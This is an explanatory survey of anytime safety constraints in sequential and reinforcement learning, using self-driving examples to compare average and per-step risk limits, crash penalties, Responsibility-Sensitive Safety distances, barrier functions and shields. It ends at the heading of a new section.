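# Anytime Safety Constraints in Sequential Learning: Keeping Risk Below a Threshold at Every Step

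## What it means to keep risk below a threshold at every step

In sequential learning, a system makes a choice, observes the result and uses it to make the next choice. This is how a website learns which advertisements attract clicks, or a robot learns how fast it can walk. Because the system learns by acting, it takes risks before it knows how large they are. Safe reinforcement learning, the field that studies such systems under safety limits, has mostly limited average risk. An anytime safety constraint instead requires that, with high probability, no step in the run exceeds a fixed level of risk.

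### A car choosing its speed

A self-driving car, for example, might set its speed ten times a second. At each step, its state consists of its position, the road surface and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Its action is the speed it picks, its reward is the distance it covers, and its cost is 1 if it collides during that step and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule for choosing a speed based on everything the car has observed so far. Each choice affects the car's next state, and the standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), in which the learner maximises reward subject to a limit on cost. When choices bring rewards but do not affect the next state, as when a website picks today's advertisement, the simpler model is a bandit problem.

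Risk is the quantity being limited. Depending on the field, it can mean a probability of harm, an expected cost or a variance. For the car, it is the probability that a given speed in a given state leads to a collision. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define risk as the probability that a policy ever reaches an error state, such as a chemical plant overheating. They look for the highest reward among policies whose risk stays under a threshold that the user sets. They keep risk separate from reward because a large penalty discourages errors but leaves their probability unknown. Variance is not a substitute for this probability either. In their grid-world example, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one that headed for the goal.

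In this example, the car's threshold is 0.001 per step, which is far too high for a real road but easy to calculate with. A violation is a step whose risk exceeds the threshold, even if the car doesn't crash, as when it takes an icy bend too fast and comes out unharmed. A car can also crash on a step whose risk is within the threshold. The safe set contains the speeds whose risk is at or below the threshold.

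In driving, the safe set has to account for later steps. A car heading towards a wall at 100 km/h from thirty metres away won't hit it in the next tenth of a second, but no later choice can prevent the collision. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, call this "delayed danger". Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, handle it by determining which actions are safe backwards from the end of the run. An action is safe only if its own expected cost is within the threshold and every state it can lead to also has a safe action.

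The car does not know its safe set, so it must estimate it using confidence bounds, which are limits computed from data that contain an unknown quantity with a stated probability. If it has driven about 3,000 steps at 50 km/h in the same conditions without a collision, it can put the risk of that speed below 0.001 with 95% confidence, because a higher risk would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023), in *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, keep two estimates of the safe set. The first contains the choices whose upper confidence bound on risk is below the threshold, which the data already support as safe. The second contains every choice whose lower bound is below the threshold, and which therefore might be safe.

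Regret is the reward lost to caution, compared with always making the best safe choice. If the best safe speed is 60 km/h and the car spends ten seconds at 40 km/h collecting evidence, its regret is about 56 metres.

### What an average hides

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps. The car takes no risk on 999 of them, and on the remaining step it overtakes on a blind bend, with a 50% chance of disaster. About half of all runs therefore end in disaster, but the average risk per step is 0.5 divided by 1,000, or 0.0005. This is half the threshold of 0.001, so the policy satisfies an average constraint.

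The standard formulation of a constrained MDP limits the expected total cost of a run, which for a run of fixed length is the expected average cost per step multiplied by the number of steps. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that a policy can meet this limit in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adds that even the optimal policy can satisfy the aggregate limit while individual runs break the limit that should hold at each point.

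### Four requirements

The risk at step t is ρ_t, the threshold is τ, and the number of steps is T. E is the average over all possible runs, and P is a probability across those runs. The risk ρ_t differs from run to run because the car meets different roads and learns from different data. The allowed chance that a guarantee fails is δ.

| Requirement | Formula | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
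| Average constraint | (E[ρ_1] + … + E[ρ_T]) / T ≤ τ | Safe steps can offset dangerous ones |
| Per-step constraint on expected cost | E[ρ_t] ≤ τ for each t | Safe runs can offset dangerous ones |
| Per-step constraint with a probability guarantee | P(ρ_t ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ for each t | A new chance of failure at every step |
| Anytime safety constraint | P(ρ_t ≤ τ for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − δ | A chance δ of a run with violations of any size |

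Hou and colleagues introduced the constraint in the last line as "probably anytime-safe", using a variance instead of the car's collision probability.

A limit on expected cost at each step implies the average constraint and rules out the blind bend. But it still averages risk, over histories instead of steps. Suppose half of all mornings are icy and the car takes a certain bend at the same speed every day, with no risk on a dry road and a risk of 0.002 on ice. The expected risk at that step is 0.001, exactly the threshold. Yet on every icy morning the risk is twice the threshold, even though the car can see the ice.

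A limit that holds given what has already happened is stronger than a limit on an expectation calculated at deployment. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) requires that, after every history the policy can reach, the expected discounted cost of the remaining future stay under a bound that depends on the current state. Its motivating case is a robot that arrives in a crowded area or a narrow passage near people, where the expectation from deployment gives no assurance of safety. US airliner certification had a comparable gap. Until the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*, the regulations did not prevent the certification of an aircraft with a hidden failure that could cause a catastrophe in combination with one other. Such a pair of failures can look very rare when averaged over a fleet, but an aircraft that already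 has the hidden failure is only one failure away from catastrophe.

When the constraint is conditioned on history, a good policy may need to remember that history. Gan and Mandal give an example in which a process starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state where one action gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. The first starting state allows no later cost, and the second allows a cost of 1. A policy that looks only at the present state must always refuse the action and gets no reward, while a policy that remembers where it started can take the action half the time. Finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an efficient general method. With memory, Gan and Mandal compute a near-optimal policy in polynomial time if the policy is allowed to exceed each bound slightly. They assume that the transition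 probabilities are known, so their method covers planning but not learning.

A learner has to estimate its risks, and its estimates can be wrong, so an anytime constraint may fail with probability up to δ. A probability guarantee and a limit on an expectation do not imply each other. The car on the icy bend meets its limit on expected cost but violates the threshold in half of all runs. An anytime constraint with δ = 5% allows any level of risk in 5% of runs. If the car were certain to crash at some step in those runs, the expected risk at that step would be at least 0.05, fifty times the threshold. An anytime constraint limits how often runs violate the threshold but not how much damage those runs do, which needs a separate limit.

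### From one step to a whole run

A small chance of failure at each step adds up. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The calculation applies to the car in two ways. If "failure" means a violation, 0.1% is the δ of a per-step guarantee, and most runs of 1,000 steps will contain a step above the threshold. If "failure" means a crash, 0.1% is the threshold itself, and a car that always drives exactly at the threshold, without ever violating it, still crashes in 63% of such runs. Keeping the crash probability of the entire run below 5% requires a much lower threshold, whatever form the constraint takes.

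The usual way to bound a run's failure probability using the probabilities at each step is the union bound, which holds that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the failure probability of a 1,000-step run to 5%, it suffices to allow 5% divided by 1,000, or 0.005%, at each step. The bound doesn't require independence, which matters because a learner's errors at neighbouring steps come from the same data. If failures were independent, the exact allowance would be 0.00513%, so the bound would be only slightly stricter than necessary. It would be far too strict if one bad estimate spoiled either every step or none, because allowing 5% per step would then give 5% for the run.

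Dividing by the number of steps fails for a run with no fixed end. Any constant chance of failure per step, however small, makes an eventual failure certain if the steps are independent, and Roderick and colleagues warn against mistaking a per-step guarantee for safety over a long run for this reason. The remedy is to let the allowance shrink. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so a learner that allows itself

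δ_t = 6δ / (π²t²)

at step t never spends more than δ in total. With δ = 5%, the first step receives 3.04%, the tenth 0.03% and the thousandth about 0.000003%. Compared with an even split over 1,000 steps, the first 24 steps get more and all later ones get less. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, use this series to prove a confidence bound that holds at every step at once, and *Optimization as Estimation with Gaussian Processes in Bandit Settings* (2015) gives both splits as alternatives.

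The stronger guarantee requires wider confidence bounds, but they widen less than the tiny allowances suggest. In the setting of Srinivas and colleagues, where the estimation errors follow a normal distribution, the width of a bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ_t. By their formula, a 5% allowance at a single step needs a margin of 2.4 standard deviations around the estimate. Covering 1,000 steps with an even split needs 4.5, while the shrinking split needs 5.9 at the thousandth step and 7.9 at the millionth. Those figures are for one candidate action, and covering ten candidate speeds raises the margin at the thousandth step from 5.9 to 6.3. The wider margin keeps the car at low speeds for longer, until its estimates are precise enough for the margin to fit under the threshold.

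The same inequality turns a strict enough limit on an average into a guarantee for the whole run. If the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most δ, then the probability of even one is at most δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to define a cost function that assigns 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe state, and it requires the expected total to be at most zero. If future costs are not discounted, the whole-run guarantee then holds exactly. The converse is false, because a policy can meet the whole-run guarantee and still exceed the limit on the expected count. For example, a policy that takes 100 unsafe steps in 1% of runs and none in the rest has an expected count of 1. It meets a 5% whole-run guarantee, but its expected count is twenty times the corresponding limit of 0.05.

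### Seven formulations in one survey

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) sorted the constraints in use into seven types and worked out how they relate. In the table, c_t is the cost at step t, τ is a fixed threshold, and τ_t is a threshold that may change from step to step.

| Formulation | What must hold | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
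| Expected cumulative cost | Expected total cost of a run ≤ τ | Equivalent to a limit on expected cost at each step with a suitable moving threshold |
| Unsafe states | Expected number of visits to unsafe states ≤ τ | Special case of expected cumulative cost |
| Joint chance constraint | Probability of ever entering an unsafe state ≤ τ | Follows from the same limit on expected visits, if later visits count in full |
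| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ τ_t for each t | Covers expected cumulative cost and unsafe states |
| Cumulative cost with certainty | Total cost ≤ τ with probability 1 | Equivalent to a limit on cost at each step, with certainty and a suitable moving threshold |
| Cost at each step with certainty, fixed threshold | c_t ≤ τ with probability 1 for each t | Special case of the moving threshold |
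| Cost at each step with certainty, moving threshold | c_t ≤ τ_t with probability 1 for each t | Covers both other formulations with certainty |

The moving threshold is the remaining budget. If a run starts with a budget of 1 and uses 0.4 on each of the first two steps, the limit for the third step is 0.2. Because costs are never negative, staying within the remaining budget at every step is equivalent to staying within the total budget at the end.

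Under this equivalence, the threshold at each step has to depend on how much of the budget the learner has already used. A learner that has used none of it may still take a large risk in a single step, so a budget does not provide the kind of per-step limit that the car needs. For example, a budget of 1 over two steps lets the learner take all of the risk at the first step or all of it at the second. Thresholds fixed in advance would have to be at least 1 at each step to allow both options, and would then also allow a total risk of 2.

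The closest entry on the list to the anytime safety constraint is the fixed threshold that must hold with certainty. The anytime constraint lowers the required probability from 1 to 1 − δ because finite data rarely justify certainty. It is also a joint chance constraint if "unsafe state" means any step whose risk exceeds the threshold.

Wachi and colleagues also recorded when each method's guarantee applies. Of the online methods listed for expected cumulative cost, only one has a guarantee during training. The others with any safety guarantee have it only after convergence. Of the eight methods listed for keeping cost below a fixed threshold with certainty, seven have a guarantee during training. According to the survey, reward is usually lower under the stricter formulations.

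### Three uses of "anytime"

The word "anytime" has at least three meanings in this literature. Hou and colleagues use it to mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice the learner makes during the run is safe.

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to training updates. Their algorithm returns a safe policy whenever someone stops it. At each update it collects a batch of runs with the current policy, estimates the expected cost and how to change the policy to reduce it, and takes a step short enough to stay within the limit. "Safe" here means that the expected cumulative cost is within its limit, so a safe policy can still take a high risk at a single step. The stated probability covers one update from a safe policy to the next, so a guarantee for a long training run would need the union bound again. They use "anytime" in the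 same sense in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), where the algorithm can also recover from an unsafe policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the requirement to training language models and extends it to policies that the algorithm runs only to explore.

In statistics, an anytime-valid bound holds at all sample sizes at once, no matter how often someone checks the data. This matters for monitoring deployed models.

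A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. For example, monitoring that is valid at every sample size will reliably detect a dangerous car, but possibly only after an accident.

### Why the first step needs prior knowledge

Before its first step on a new road, the car has ten speeds to choose from and no data, so any combination of safe and unsafe speeds is possible. Even if it chooses at random, at least one speed has a probability of 10% or less of being chosen. If that speed is the only safe one, the first step is a violation with a probability of at least 90%, so no algorithm can guarantee a risk of 5% or less at the first step without some prior information about the road.

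Roderick and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Markov decision processes, and *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) does so for the control of systems with unknown linear dynamics. The usual remedy is a known safe action, one whose risk the designers know to be within the threshold before learning starts. For the car, it might be a speed of 30 km/h.

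A known safe action makes the first step safe, but to try other actions safely, the learner also needs an assumption that connects their risk to the risk of those it has tried. If the risk at 30 km/h carries no information about the risk at 31, the car must stay at 30. Suppose instead that the risk at 30 km/h is at most 0.0004 and rises by at most 0.00003 for each additional km/h. Then every speed up to 50 is within the threshold of 0.001. If driving at 50 shows that the risk there is at most 0.0007, the car can then go up to 60 within the threshold.

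Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that some such continuity is necessary for the region of safe exploration to grow. Their learner starts with a set of possible next states for each state and action, and takes an action only if every possible next state leaves it a safe way to continue. The data it gathers rule out some of these possibilities, including for states and actions just outside the region it has visited, so the region expands. In simulated control tasks, the learner violated no safety constraints and reached an equilibrium within a few rounds. At equilibrium, the learner can't expand the region with the data it has or gather more informative data inside it, so it never finds out whether any choices outside the region are also safe.

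The connection can be similarity between actions rather than smoothness. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who practises a few feet above the ground before crossing between two towers. Their algorithm starts with an initial safe set and a measure of how far the effects of one action can differ from those of a similar action elsewhere. It learns about dangerous places from harmless ones that resemble them. Its guarantee covers the entire training run, in environments with chance events.

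Researchers who don't assume a known safe action allow violations but limit their total. Zuo and colleagues assume only that some safe policy exists, and add up the amounts by which the expected cost of each step exceeds the threshold. Steps below the threshold don't offset those above it. Their bound on this sum grows roughly with the square root of the number of training episodes, so it about doubles when the number of episodes quadruples. Violations therefore become rarer or smaller as training goes on, but the learner can still exceed the threshold early in training.

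## Learning to overtake: why a large penalty for crashes is not enough

The simplest way to teach a car not to crash is to subtract reward whenever it does. The learner then only has to maximise its expected reward, with no separate constraint. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) examined this approach for a car that learns to overtake. They concluded that it can't make crashes rare enough and proposed enforcing safety outside the learned part of the system.

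### How large the penalty must be

In their analysis, the risk is the probability that a drive ends in a crash, and the threshold is p. A drive without a crash earns a total reward between −1 and 1, with more for a smooth overtake and less for staying behind a slow vehicle. A drive with a crash earns −r.

Suppose a reckless policy earns a reward of 1 on every drive except the one in 100,000 that ends in a crash. A careful policy never crashes, but it misses some chances to overtake and earns 0.9 on average. With a penalty of 1,000, crashes lower the reckless policy's average only to about 0.99, so the learner chooses it. The careful policy has the higher average only if the penalty exceeds about 10,000.

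A crash penalty of r, incurred with probability p, lowers the expected reward by p·r. If that loss is small compared with the gain from driving recklessly, the learner accepts the crashes, so r has to be far larger than 1/p. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example p = 10⁻⁹. Rewards for crash-free drives differ by at most 2, so a penalty above about 2 × 10⁹ outweighs any possible gain. A penalty of 10¹⁰ is more than enough, since it lowers the expected reward by 10.

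### What the penalty does to learning

A penalty of this size makes the expected reward very hard to estimate. The variance of a drive's total reward R is E[R²] − (E[R])². Crashes alone contribute p·r² to the first term, and the expected reward can't be further from zero than p·r + (1 − p). Therefore

Var[R] ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)²

which is close to p·r² when r is much larger than 1/p. With p = 10⁻⁹ and r = 10¹⁰, the first term is 10¹¹ and the second is about 121. The variance is therefore about 100 billion, whereas without crashes it would be at most 1. The standard deviation is about 316,000, although the expected reward is only around −10. Estimating that expectation with a standard error of 1 would take 100 billion drives.

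The learner in this analysis uses a policy gradient. It runs a batch of drives, then makes the choices from high-reward drives more likely and those from low-reward drives less likely. With a million drives per batch, 99.9% of batches include no crash, so the penalty never appears in their data. In the remaining 0.1%, a single crash lowers the batch average by 10,000, a thousand times the penalty's true effect on the expected reward. The update then depends almost entirely on what the car happened to do in that one drive. Subtracting a baseline from each reward, a common way to reduce variance, doesn't help much here because the learner has to estimate the baseline from the same data.

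The learner also has to wait for a crash. If each drive has a crash probability of p, the first crash comes after 1/p drives on average, or a billion in this example. After a billion drives, there is still a 37% chance that the car has not crashed, and in that case the learner can't distinguish it from a car that never crashes.

Testing has the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the probability of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software. They doubt that near misses, which are more frequent, predict the rare, difficult crashes, or that simulation solves the problem. A simulator may accurately reproduce the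 accident rate of one driving policy and still be wrong about another, whose odd manoeuvres confuse human drivers in ways that the simulator does not model.

### Desires and hard constraints

The remedy in the 2016 paper splits the policy into a learned part and a fixed part. The learned part takes in the traffic situation and outputs "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle. The label specifies whether the car should give way to that vehicle, go ahead of it or keep its distance.

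The fixed part is a planner that converts the desires into a trajectory. It scores each candidate trajectory by how closely it follows the desires. A "give way" label, for example, worsens the score unless the car reaches the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner then picks the trajectory with the best score among those that satisfy a set of hard constraints. The car may not leave the road, and it may not come close to a place where it predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time. The learner can't trade these constraints for reward, however badly it chooses its desires. Because the planner handles crashes, the reward no longer needs an enormous crash penalty, and the variance caused by that penalty disappears.

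Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this on a double merge, where vehicles enter from the left and the right and many need to cross to the other side before the road divides. A drive took about 250 decisions, at ten per second. They arranged the decisions in a graph, from whether to change lane down to how to treat each vehicle, to shorten the span over which the learner had to trace consequences. The lower decisions needed only 20 to 30 steps of data. The neural networks first imitated human drivers and then improved in a simulator, where two groups of cars took turns learning and serving as traffic for ten rounds.

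The published results are videos, with no collision rate and no comparison with other methods. The software and data were proprietary, and the authors call the work a "demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". At that point, the variance argument, rather than measured safety, supported the design.

### A following distance with a proof

In the demonstration, each planned trajectory covered one second, but a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs five seconds to stop. The hard constraints must therefore also rule out the delayed danger described in the previous section.

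The 2017 paper, written at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, provides such constraints under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They are meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided that other drivers stay within stated limits. They do not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if the cars beside it swerve into it, and avoiding all such situations would mean not driving at all.

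For a car following another in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min.

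Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake, reaches 21 m/s, and then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore 40.4 metres, about the same as under the two-second rule. Most of this gap is needed because the rear car is only guaranteed to brake at 4 m/s². If it were guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², 12.8 metres would be enough.

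While the gap is larger than d_min, the car can drive freely. When the gap falls below d_min, the car has to start braking at b_min or harder within the response time, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula describes exactly this response, so the cars can't collide in the meantime. Afterwards the car is either at a safe distance or stationary, and the same argument applies again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a proof by induction that covers a drive of any length. Under the assumptions, the chance of failure is zero at every step, so the proof needs no averaging and has no δ to divide among the steps. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm that the cars don't collide in the direction of travel.

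A learned driver can use the rule without any change to how it learns. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an arrangement in which the complex driving system is in control as long as the RSS condition holds. When the condition fails, a simple controller takes over and carries out the braking response, then hands control back once the condition holds with some margin.

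### Leaving a safe next step

The induction works because, from every safe state, some action leads to another safe state. Control theorists call a set of states forward-invariant if the system, once inside, never leaves. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as keeping the system inside such a set.

A barrier function h measures how much room is left. It is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For a car approaching a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus the distance the car needs to stop. The car in the previous section, thirty metres from a wall at 100 km/h, needs 48 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 m/s². Its h is −18 metres, so it left the safe set well before any impact.

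For a controller that acts in steps, *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives the condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·h(current state)

where η is a constant between 0 and 1. With η = 0.2, a car with 10 metres to spare must have at least 8 metres left after the next step, then at least 6.4. The margin can shrink but never becomes negative. A larger η lets the car approach the boundary faster. If every state in the safe set has an action that meets the condition, the learner can choose freely among those actions and the car remains safe.

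Shields apply the same principle to systems with a finite number of states and actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a program that monitors the learner's choices and corrects any that would break a formal safety rule. The shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when, but no knowledge of how the learner works. In the paper's experiments, shielded learners performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

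Looking far enough ahead can require a lot of computation. If three vehicles each have four possible actions at each step, ten steps allow 64¹⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid checking them all by predicting one manoeuvre per vehicle and surrounding it with a margin that grows over time. Their car may enter a junction only if its own predicted path stays clear of every margin until it has finished the turn.

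### Penalised and shielded drivers at a junction

Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) compared a penalty with a shield in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*. Their simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding a pedestrian, another car or both. The penalised learner earned 1 for completing the turn and lost between 1 and 5 for a collision, depending on the version.

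To build the shield, they divided positions and speeds into a grid and calculated, for each state and action, the probability of completing the turn without a collision if the car took that action and then drove as safely as possible. The shielded learner could choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 0.9999. If none qualified, it took the safest available action. They then ran each trained policy through 10,000 simulations.

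| Scenario | Penalised learner | Shielded learner | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.63% collisions, 22.7 steps | 0.00%, 17.2 steps | 0.05%, 41.8 steps |
| Car | 0.20% collisions, 14.8 steps | 0.00%, 22.4 steps | 2.18%, 26.6 steps |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.96% collisions, 22.2 steps | 0.00%, 28.5 steps | 3.62%, 42.1 steps |

The shield made the turn about 50% slower when there was another car, faster when there was only a pedestrian, and 28% slower when there were both. It also protected the car during training. Even a policy that chose randomly among the permitted actions had no collisions, although it took more than 75 steps to complete the turn.

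According to the variance argument, keeping the crash probability at 0.0001 requires a penalty well above 10,000, but the largest penalty tested in this experiment was 5. Even at 5, the car stayed at its starting position, probably because attempting the turn has a higher expected reward than staying put only if the car crashes in fewer than one attempt in six. A car that has just started learning may crash more often than that. A penalty can therefore be too small to make crashes rare enough and still large enough to stop the car from learning to drive.

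At 95% confidence, zero collisions in 10,000 runs are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.0003, three times the tolerated level, so they do not confirm the 0.9999 guarantee. The guarantee has to come from the calculation, which does not limit the risk accumulated over several actions. An action with a 0.00009 chance of an immediate crash passes the test if a perfectly safe continuation exists. The car can then take another such action at the next step, and after twenty of them its total risk is about 0.0018, eighteen times what the threshold allows. The random policy had no collisions, which suggests that this accumulation was small at the simulated junction, but the rule does not prevent it in general.

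Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that choosing a better rule cannot always solve the problem. If the tolerated probability is zero, a shield that checks each step separately keeps the entire run safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. They prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in some decision problems.

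Their counterexample amounts to a car that is placed on one of two roads with equal probability. Each road has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the risk threshold for the run is 50%. A policy that would take the shortcut on only one road is just within the threshold, while a policy that would take it on both always crashes. When the car is on the first road, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the second. If the shield blocks the first road's shortcut, it interferes with an acceptable policy that would take only that one. If it permits that shortcut, it has to block the one on the second road, which interferes with an acceptable policy that would take only the second.

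A shield can stay within the threshold by assuming the worst about every path the agent did not take, but in the experiments of Heck and colleagues such a shield was no more permissive than a zero-risk shield. An alternative is to start with only the safest actions and add others one at a time from recorded runs, as long as the worst policy the shield would then permit stays within the threshold. This keeps the guarantee and permits considerably more, but may require many recorded actions.

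The number of states is another limit. The grid of Bouton and colleagues had 204 states for the learner's car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To avoid calculating them all, they treated the other car and the pedestrian as separate problems and permitted only actions that were acceptable in both. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, object that this approach does not carry over to continuous spaces with many dimensions. They train a neural network to judge whether the next few states are safe, and combine it with a limit on average cost. During training, they penalize the car for breaking either constraint and increase the weight of that penalty when it does. The car can therefore still violate both constraints while it learns, and there is no proof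 that the network's judgements are correct.

### Perception, other drivers and excessive caution

A proof that a following distance is safe depends on the accuracy of the numbers that go into it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what happens when those numbers are wrong or unknown. Intel funded the study while its test fleet was using RSS. There is always a small chance of a series of bad sensor readings, and taking enough readings to push that chance below one in a billion per hour may take longer than the car has to react. Exactly how hard the car can brake is also uncertain, because it depends on worn tyres, wet brakes and the strip of road under the wheels.

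Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed redundant sensors to handle perception errors. If two systems each miss a vehicle in one hour out of 100,000, and they fail independently, both will miss it in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could then check each system against about 100,000 hours of recorded data instead of a billion. This advantage disappears if the failures are correlated, for instance because heavy rain blinds both systems. Another approach is to build the error into the safe set. If a distance reading can be wrong by up to two metres, the controller can subtract two metres from h. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) develops barrier functions for controllers that have only an estimate of the state.

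Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s approaches one travelling at 20 m/s, and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² while the front car brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres, the difference between the rear car's stopping distance of 56.25 metres and the front car's 50 metres. But the rear car gains 12.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it hits the front car while both are still braking. The original proof assumed that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. The corrected formula also checks the gap when the speeds are equal.

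Other drivers can break the assumptions too. The car ahead might slow down faster than b_max because it hits a fallen boulder, or swerve to reveal a stationary vehicle. Raising b_max covers more of these cases but lengthens the gap. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap in the worked example would grow from 40 to 65 metres. For cars five metres long, that would cut a lane's capacity from about 1,600 vehicles an hour to about 1,000. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and want regulators to set the parameters.

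Road conditions make the trade-off much steeper. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate required gaps ranging from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has far better brakes, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the car ahead has excellent grip. A car that always allowed for the worst case would be useless on a dry summer road. The researchers therefore propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The car can then drive less cautiously, but it may still misidentify its current conditions, and misjudging a single patch of ice would invalidate the proof.

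Isele and colleagues address this timidity by letting the car learn within its safety margins. Each of their networks trained on 20,000 simulated junction crossings, with no recorded collisions. The network that learned to keep its distance often waited a little longer than necessary in light traffic and went at the first opportunity in heavy traffic. It did much better than a fixed rule with a larger margin, although more crossings ran out of time as training went on. They also tried it on a real car in Mountain View, California.

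The formal guarantee from Isele and colleagues is much weaker than this record. It assumes that other drivers follow a known distribution and are not trying to cause a crash. In their illustrative example, the chance that a given vehicle leaves its predicted margin is at most about 0.9%. With ten vehicles, the union bound on the chance that at least one does so is 9%.

### Disturbances with an unknown distribution

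RSS plans for the worst case, and the shields need transition probabilities. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) study systems for which neither is satisfactory, because they are subject to random disturbances with an unknown distribution. The paper assumes that the dynamics are known, the disturbances are independent and stay within a known range, and samples of the disturbances are available.

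A system can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if its safe region contains a robust invariant set, meaning a set of states that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of. Without such a set, every state in the safe region has some sequence of disturbances that would push the system out of the region. The chance of such a sequence within a fixed number of steps never falls below some positive level, so one eventually occurs.

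The method first computes an invariant set, which requires no samples. It then uses samples to find other starting states from which the system reaches that set within K steps, with at most an ε chance of failure at each step. Once inside the set, the system faces no further risk, so the probability of staying safe forever is at least (1 − ε)^K. This guarantee depends on the samples being representative. The chance that they are not is at most δ for the whole certificate, and δ was 0.1% in the experiments. For ε = 3% and a barrier function with 15 coefficients, the method requires about 1,500 samples.

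In one two-dimensional example, worst-case analysis could certify only 10% of the safe region. The sampling method certified about 86%, and for half of that area the guaranteed probability of permanent safety was at least 80%. From one starting point, that probability was 94%. A method published earlier in 2026 covers only a fixed number of steps, and its bound shrinks with every step. In the same example, it therefore guarantees a less than 5% probability of staying safe over 100 steps.

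The test systems were small mathematical models with at most six dimensions, and none involved a vehicle in traffic. Independence would also be hard to defend on a road, where other drivers react to what the car does. A car in traffic has no robust invariant set unless something limits how other drivers may behave, because even a car stopped in its lane is safe only if the driver behind it brakes.

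## Cost budgets: meeting a limit on average or at every moment

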